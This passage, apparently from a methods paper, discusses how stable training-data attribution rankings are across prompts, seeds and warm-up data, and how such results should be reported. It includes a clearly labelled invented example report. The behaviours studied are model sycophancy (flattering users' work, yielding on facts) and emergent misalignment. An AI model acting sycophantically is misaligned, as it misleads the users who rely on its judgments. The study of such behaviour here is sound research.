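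If leaving out a topic changes the list of top-ranked documents, but random halves of the prompts within each topic give similar lists, the prompts probably measure two behaviours. For example, some training documents might lead a model to flatter users about their work, while others lead it to give in to them on facts. Splitting "sycophancy" into two dispositions would then be more accurate than averaging the two behaviours.

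### Variation between training runs

A ranking can also change because the model changed. *f-INE* gives an example in which a small classifier learned to recognise handwritten digits. Swapping the order of the first two training images of one class changed their influence scores. The same image scored high when it came first and much lower when it came second.

The choice of data for a warm-up training run can matter even more. LESS trains the model briefly on part of the candidate data, then computes gradients at checkpoints from that run. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated the warm-up with six different subsets of data while keeping the candidates, target examples and scoring rule fixed. Some pairs of runs shared only 7 per cent of their top 500 examples. These differences affected performance, with models trained on the selected examples scoring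 between 57.35 and 62.57 on a multilingual question-answering test.

The table collects measurements of this kind.

| Source | What changed | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Training seed | Correlation | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Yang and colleagues | Warm-up data | Overlap of top 500 | 0.070 to 0.674, median 0.424 |
| Yang and colleagues | Warm-up data | Rank correlation | 0.100 to 0.843, median 0.552 |
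| *SCARV*, scores based on loss | Training seed | Spearman correlation | 0.33 |
| *SCARV*, scores based on gradients | Training seed | Spearman correlation | 0.88 |
| K and Søgaard, leaving out one example and retraining | Starting values | Spearman correlation | 0.004 and 0.037 |

These figures don't show whether warm-up data, seeds or prompts matter most, because the studies use different models, data and measures of agreement. Even the two *SCARV* figures, which come from the same dataset, differ greatly because they are based on different scores. There is also no natural way to equate a new seed with a new warm-up subset, so the amounts of change aren't comparable. The effect of changing prompts depends on how many there are, so any comparison between prompts and seeds holds only for a particular number of prompts.

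A fair comparison requires training several models with different seeds and scoring the same documents for each model with the same two separate prompt sets. Suppose lasting differences between documents have a variance of 1, differences specific to one training run add 0.25, and the choice of 44 prompts adds 0.4. Without other noise, the scores would correlate as follows.

| What differs between the two rankings | Correlation of scores |
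|---|---|
| Training run only | 0.85 |
| Prompts only | 0.76 |
| Both | 0.61 |

Using 440 prompts would raise the last figure to 0.78, averaging over five training runs would raise it to 0.69, and doing both would raise it to 0.92. If retraining the model is too expensive, checkpoints from one run can be used in place of separate runs, but they share most of their training and will probably make the ranking look more stable than it is.

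Whether variation between training runs counts as error depends on what the attribution is for. A researcher explaining the behaviour of one released model can hold that model fixed, but one predicting the effect of removing documents and retraining has to account for the variation, because the new model will come from a new run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that attribution should predict how the data affects the whole distribution of outputs across training runs.

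An average over runs can still hide an important difference. *f-INE* compares a document whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1 per cent with one whose removal raises it by 1 per cent in a tenth of runs. The averages are equal, but the first matters more to someone who will retrain once, and the second to someone who will retrain many times and keep the best model. The paper instead defines influence by how easily a statistical test can tell models trained with the document from models trained without it. If such a test has a false alarm rate α and a miss rate β, the influence is

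μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A document whose effect disappears among the ordinary differences between runs has a μ near zero.

Yang and colleagues propose addressing LESS's dependence on warm-up data differently, by warming up the model on the target examples. This removes one source of variation but makes the ranking depend on the prompts through both the warm-up and the scoring. Anyone resampling the prompts would have to repeat the warm-up for every new set.

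### From pattern to next step

A ranking can show more than one of these patterns. Researchers should drop the claim about individual documents only if the remedies for the other patterns have failed. Even then, a claim about groups of documents or sources may hold.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The halves agree, but an unrelated control gives nearly the same list | Documents that score highly for most behaviours | Correct for gradient size or shared directions and test again, or describe the documents as generally influential |
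| The halves disagree, and no prompt or topic stands out | Too few prompts | Add prompts from the same source |
| Halves within each topic agree, but the topics disagree | Two or more behaviours under one name | Split the disposition |
| Leaving out one prompt changes much of the list | A very large gradient, a grading error or a topic with only one prompt | Inspect the prompt, correct any error, and add prompts on the same topic |
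| The lists share few documents but many groups | Near-copies or interchangeable documents | Group the documents and rank the groups |
| The ranking holds across prompts but changes between training runs | Randomness in training | Average over runs, or limit the claim to one trained model |
| Single documents still change places after more prompts and training runs, or removing them has no more effect than removing random ones | Document effects too small or too interdependent to separate | Withdraw the document-level claim |

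## Reporting how much an attribution depends on its prompts

Readers can judge how far to trust a ranking only if its authors report how much it changed with other prompts. The closest published standards cover evaluations of language models, which also average over a sample of prompts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires a measure of uncertainty, its confidence level and the number of runs. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), which covers software engineering tools built on language models, also asks for the exact prompts, the model version and the date, because a commercial model can change under the same name.

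Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a checklist for research on misalignment. They recommend reporting and justifying sample sizes, sampling several completions per prompt, rewording prompts, using negative controls and including a short paragraph on what the evidence doesn't establish. They point out that many studies of emergent misalignment use only about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten.

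### The minimum to report

For attributions, the list needs some additions, because the result is a ranking and not a single rate.

| What to report | Error it helps readers catch |
|---|---|
| The prompt population that the ranking is meant to cover | Applying a ranking based on chat to agent tasks |
| The source of the prompts and the rule for selecting them | One author's habits, or prompts picked for their results |
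| The number of prompts, wordings per prompt and completions per wording | A large total that hides a small number of prompts |
| The unit of resampling | Intervals that are too narrow because they treat completions or rewordings of one prompt as independent |
| Median split-half agreement over about 1,000 splits, with its range | A lucky split, or prompt sets that overlap |
| Top-k overlap beside its chance level, with k and the number of documents | An overlap that is high only because the lists cover much of the data |
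| The inclusion frequency of every document shown | Examples that owe their place to a few prompts |
| Agreement with a second source, corrected for unreliability | A ranking that holds for one source only |
| Agreement with a negative control | Documents that rank high for every behaviour |

Reports can easily omit the resampling unit, though it can greatly affect the estimated uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, cites evidence that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated sampling of the same question. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) audits product recommendations over 37,000 runs, but part of its analysis rests on 50 prompts. For that part, resampling whole prompts gave clearly wider intervals than counting every observation separately.

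Reporting the chance level takes one extra number, or one extra line in a graph. Anders and colleagues plot the expected agreement of unrelated rankings underneath their results. A stricter baseline can show where the agreement comes from. In one of Zhou's datasets, the similarities between models correlated at 0.79 across halves of the questions. When Zhou shuffled the order of the passages that each model had chosen, the correlation was still 0.70, but it fell to 0.31 when he replaced the passages with random ones. Most of the stability therefore came from which passages each model chose rather than from their order.

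When an attribution weights completions by a judge's grades, the report should also give the judge's version, its instructions and the formula that turns grades into weights. Gupta and colleagues graded the same set of answers with different judge settings, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also object to leading phrases in the judge's instructions, such as "I am worried it might be harmful". Paulo and colleagues removed that phrase and found that the grades barely changed, but they don't report whether the ranking of conversations changed.

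### What to release

The most useful file to release is the score matrix, since anyone who has it can repeat the split-half test, the bootstrap and the leave-one-out checks in minutes. For 10,000 documents and 120 prompts, it takes up about five megabytes. The prompts, completions, grades, code and random seeds should go with it. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) recommends keeping the full text of every output so others can rescore it if the original scoring rule proves faulty.

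For a billion documents, the same matrix would take 480 gigabytes. The researcher can instead release the average gradient of each block of prompts, as described earlier. These gradients are useful only to people who have the model and the training data. For everyone else, the researcher can publish scores for all documents that reach the top 10,000 in any block and for a random sample of the rest.

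Many developers can't publish their training data because of privacy, copyright or competition. They can still release the score matrix with a random number in place of each document, because none of the stability tests uses the text. Random numbers are safer than codes computed from the text, since anyone with a copy of a document could compute its code and confirm that it was in the training data. Adding each document's source, length and near-duplicate group would also let outsiders compare groups of documents.

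Readers will also want to know what the top documents are about. Kowal and colleagues group training examples by the internal features they activate and show the total influence of each group, such as examples about conspiracy theories or criminality. A developer could publish such a summary without the documents and let an independent reviewer check it against a sample of them. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a study of medical triage, similarly makes its code, model outputs and physician-written cases public, and provides de-identified messages from real patients on request.

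*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* releases its code and data but withholds the harmful answers generated for the study. That is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking how those answers were labelled. Publishing the labels and scores would at least let them check how stable the ranking is.

### Selective reporting

Choosing prompts after seeing the ranking can make almost any document look influential. Suppose a conversation has no effect on sycophancy, so its scores on 120 prompts are normally distributed around zero. If a researcher keeps only the 60 prompts with the highest scores, the conversation's average score will be about ten standard errors above zero, with the standard error calculated from those 60 prompts. The conversation will also score well in both halves of any split of those prompts, so a split-half test won't reveal the problem. Real cases are usually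 subtler, as when a researcher replaces a few prompts because they "gave odd results".

Researchers should fix the prompts and the analysis before scoring any documents, and keep proof that they did. Zhou kept the frozen plans with checksums, short codes that change if anyone edits a file. If the prompts have to change later, researchers should report both rankings and test the new one on fresh prompts. Gupta and colleagues accept exploratory work as long as researchers label it as such. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports both a simple test on 20 paired items and the more complex preregistered analysis, and explains why the simple test takes priority with so few items.

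Examples from the top of a single list are another problem, because they are vivid and readers tend to remember them better than the statistics. Kowal and colleagues warn that people who look for what a few top examples have in common may miss patterns or see the ones they expect. Paulo and colleagues print ten of the most influential conversations and the ten least influential, including the undercover story and the Scrum answer, but readers can't tell from the paper how often either would keep its place with other questions.

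One remedy is to choose examples by a rule, such as the whole top ten or a random ten from the top 100, and to print each one's inclusion frequency beside it. It also helps to put the examples in context. *LoRIF* uses a language model to rate the relevance of the top-ranked document for each of 1,000 randomly sampled queries before showing any examples. The paper notes that these ratings don't describe the documents further down the lists.

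Good prompts are scarce, so it is hard to avoid using the same ones to attribute and to evaluate. If removing the top-ranked documents reduces sycophancy on the prompts that produced the ranking, part of the reduction may be specific to those prompts. Kowal and colleagues compute attributions from the model's most extreme responses to the evaluation questions. Paulo and colleagues ranked the data with half of their questions and included that half in their evaluation. This overlap affects their comparison between groups of questions less, because that comparison also covers groups they did not use for the ranking.

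The best remedy is a separate evaluation set, preferably from another source. If none is available, the researcher can split the prompts at random, compute attributions with one half, evaluate on the other, and then swap the halves. The drawback is that each ranking then uses half as many prompts.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

Gupta and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does, functional evidence shows that the behaviour has harmful effects in realistic use, and causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour occurs. They count a training signal among the possible causes and require an intervention to establish that it is one. By this standard, an influence score is not enough to call a document a cause, because it only estimates the result of an intervention, such as retraining without the document, that nobody has carried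 out.

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt set | "These documents ranked highest for these 120 prompts." | "These documents matter most for sycophancy." |
| Split halves that agree | "More prompts from this source would give a similar ranking." | "The ranking holds for users in general." |
| A second source that agrees after correction | "The ranking holds for both sources." | "These documents cause sycophancy." |
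| Retraining, with random removals for comparison and fresh test prompts | "Removing these 100 documents reduced sycophancy on the test prompts." | "Each of these documents causes sycophancy." |

A study does not have to work through every row in order, because the evidence needed depends on the claim, as Gupta and colleagues stress. If a study takes a list of documents from a single prompt set and successfully retrains without them, it shows that removing those documents worked, but not that another prompt set would have produced the same list.

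One objection is that waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous when the possible harm is large. Gupta and colleagues agree that weak evidence can justify precautions, but they don't think it justifies describing a finding as settled. A developer might sensibly drop 100 suspect conversations after one unstable ranking, because losing them would do little harm. Publicly blaming the company that supplied them would require much better evidence.

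### An invented report

The study below is invented, but its figures are consistent with each other and with the formulas in the earlier sections.

> This ranking estimates which of 10,000 fine-tuning conversations made the model more sycophantic. It is meant to cover single messages in English in which a user shares some work or an opinion and asks for a verdict. The 120 prompts are a random sample of 2,400 such messages from user logs, and the list was final before scoring began. Each prompt has one wording and eight completions, and the judge marked 34 per cent of the 960 completions as sycophantic. Over 1,000 random splits, scores from the two halves of the prompt set had a median correlation of 0.62 (95 per cent range 0.55 to 0.68), which implies a reliability of 0.77 for the full set. The halves' top-100 lists shared a median of 22 conversations (15 to 29), compared with one by chance.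 Scores from one random half of the prompts correlated at 0.93 with scores from new completions of the same prompts, and at 0.81 with scores from reworded versions. The five highest-ranked conversations, shown in the appendix, entered the top 100 in 99, 96, 98, 90 and 94 per cent of 1,000 bootstrap draws of whole prompts. Two teachers wrote a second set of 120 prompts, which covers disputes about facts and has a reliability of 0.71. Scores from the two sets correlate at 0.50, or 0.68 after correction for unreliability (95 per cent interval 0.57 to 0.79). Our rule was to pool the sets only if the lower limit exceeded 0.9, so the appendix gives a separate ranking for each. As a negative control, scores for formality correlate at 0.31 with the sycophancy scores from the logs, and the two top-100 lists share six conversations. Another 120 messages from the same logs would probably give similar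 scores overall but a noticeably different top 100. The ranking carries over only partly to disputes about facts. We did not retrain the model, so we don't know whether removing these conversations would make it less sycophantic.

A report that gave only the reliability of 0.77 would leave readers with too much confidence in the top 100.

### Three published studies

The table compares two of the 2026 studies discussed earlier with the list.

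| Item | Paulo and colleagues | *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt population | Only "simple questions" meant to draw out harmful answers | Harmful requests, alone or mixed with harmless ones |
| Source and selection | Two earlier papers, with every question in print | Named benchmarks, with the number of prompts from some of them |
| Prompts, wordings, completions | 44, one and ten | 3,986 to 5,326 in the main sets and one wording; no sampling, because the score uses the probability of "I can't" |
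| Agreement between separate halves | Not reported | Not reported; the main comparisons use overlapping sets |
| Top-k overlap and chance level | Neither | Overlap only |
| Inclusion frequencies | None for the 20 conversations shown | None for the examples discussed |
| Second source | None, but three groups of questions from the same papers | None, but a set that adds harmless prompts from the same pool |
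| Negative control | None with unrelated prompts | None with unrelated prompts |
| Retraining | 12 runs per filter, with random removal for comparison | One seed, without random removal |

Both studies describe their prompts well but give little information about how individual documents moved in the rankings. Paulo and colleagues have much stronger evidence from retraining, though it supports their claims about filtering better than their claim that the rankings are robust.

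*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* states its limits clearly, but its abstract is less cautious. The abstract reports that retraining without certain examples improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points, which is nine more correct results on 200 test prompts. All 34 removed examples were refusals, leaving 66 refusals and 100 helpful answers, and that imbalance alone could have made the model refuse fewer harmless requests. The paper says random removals, separate test prompts and more seeds are needed before crediting the method. A more accurate summary would be that accuracy rose by 4.5 points in one run, possibly because the data contained fewer refusals.

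Kowal and colleagues explain how they chose the responses used for attribution and tested the rankings on two models and two traits. In the main text, they don't report the number of evaluation questions or how much the rankings from one response overlap with those from five. They say the similar retraining results suggest that the highest-ranked examples are "consistently and robustly misaligned", but those results don't support so strong a claim.
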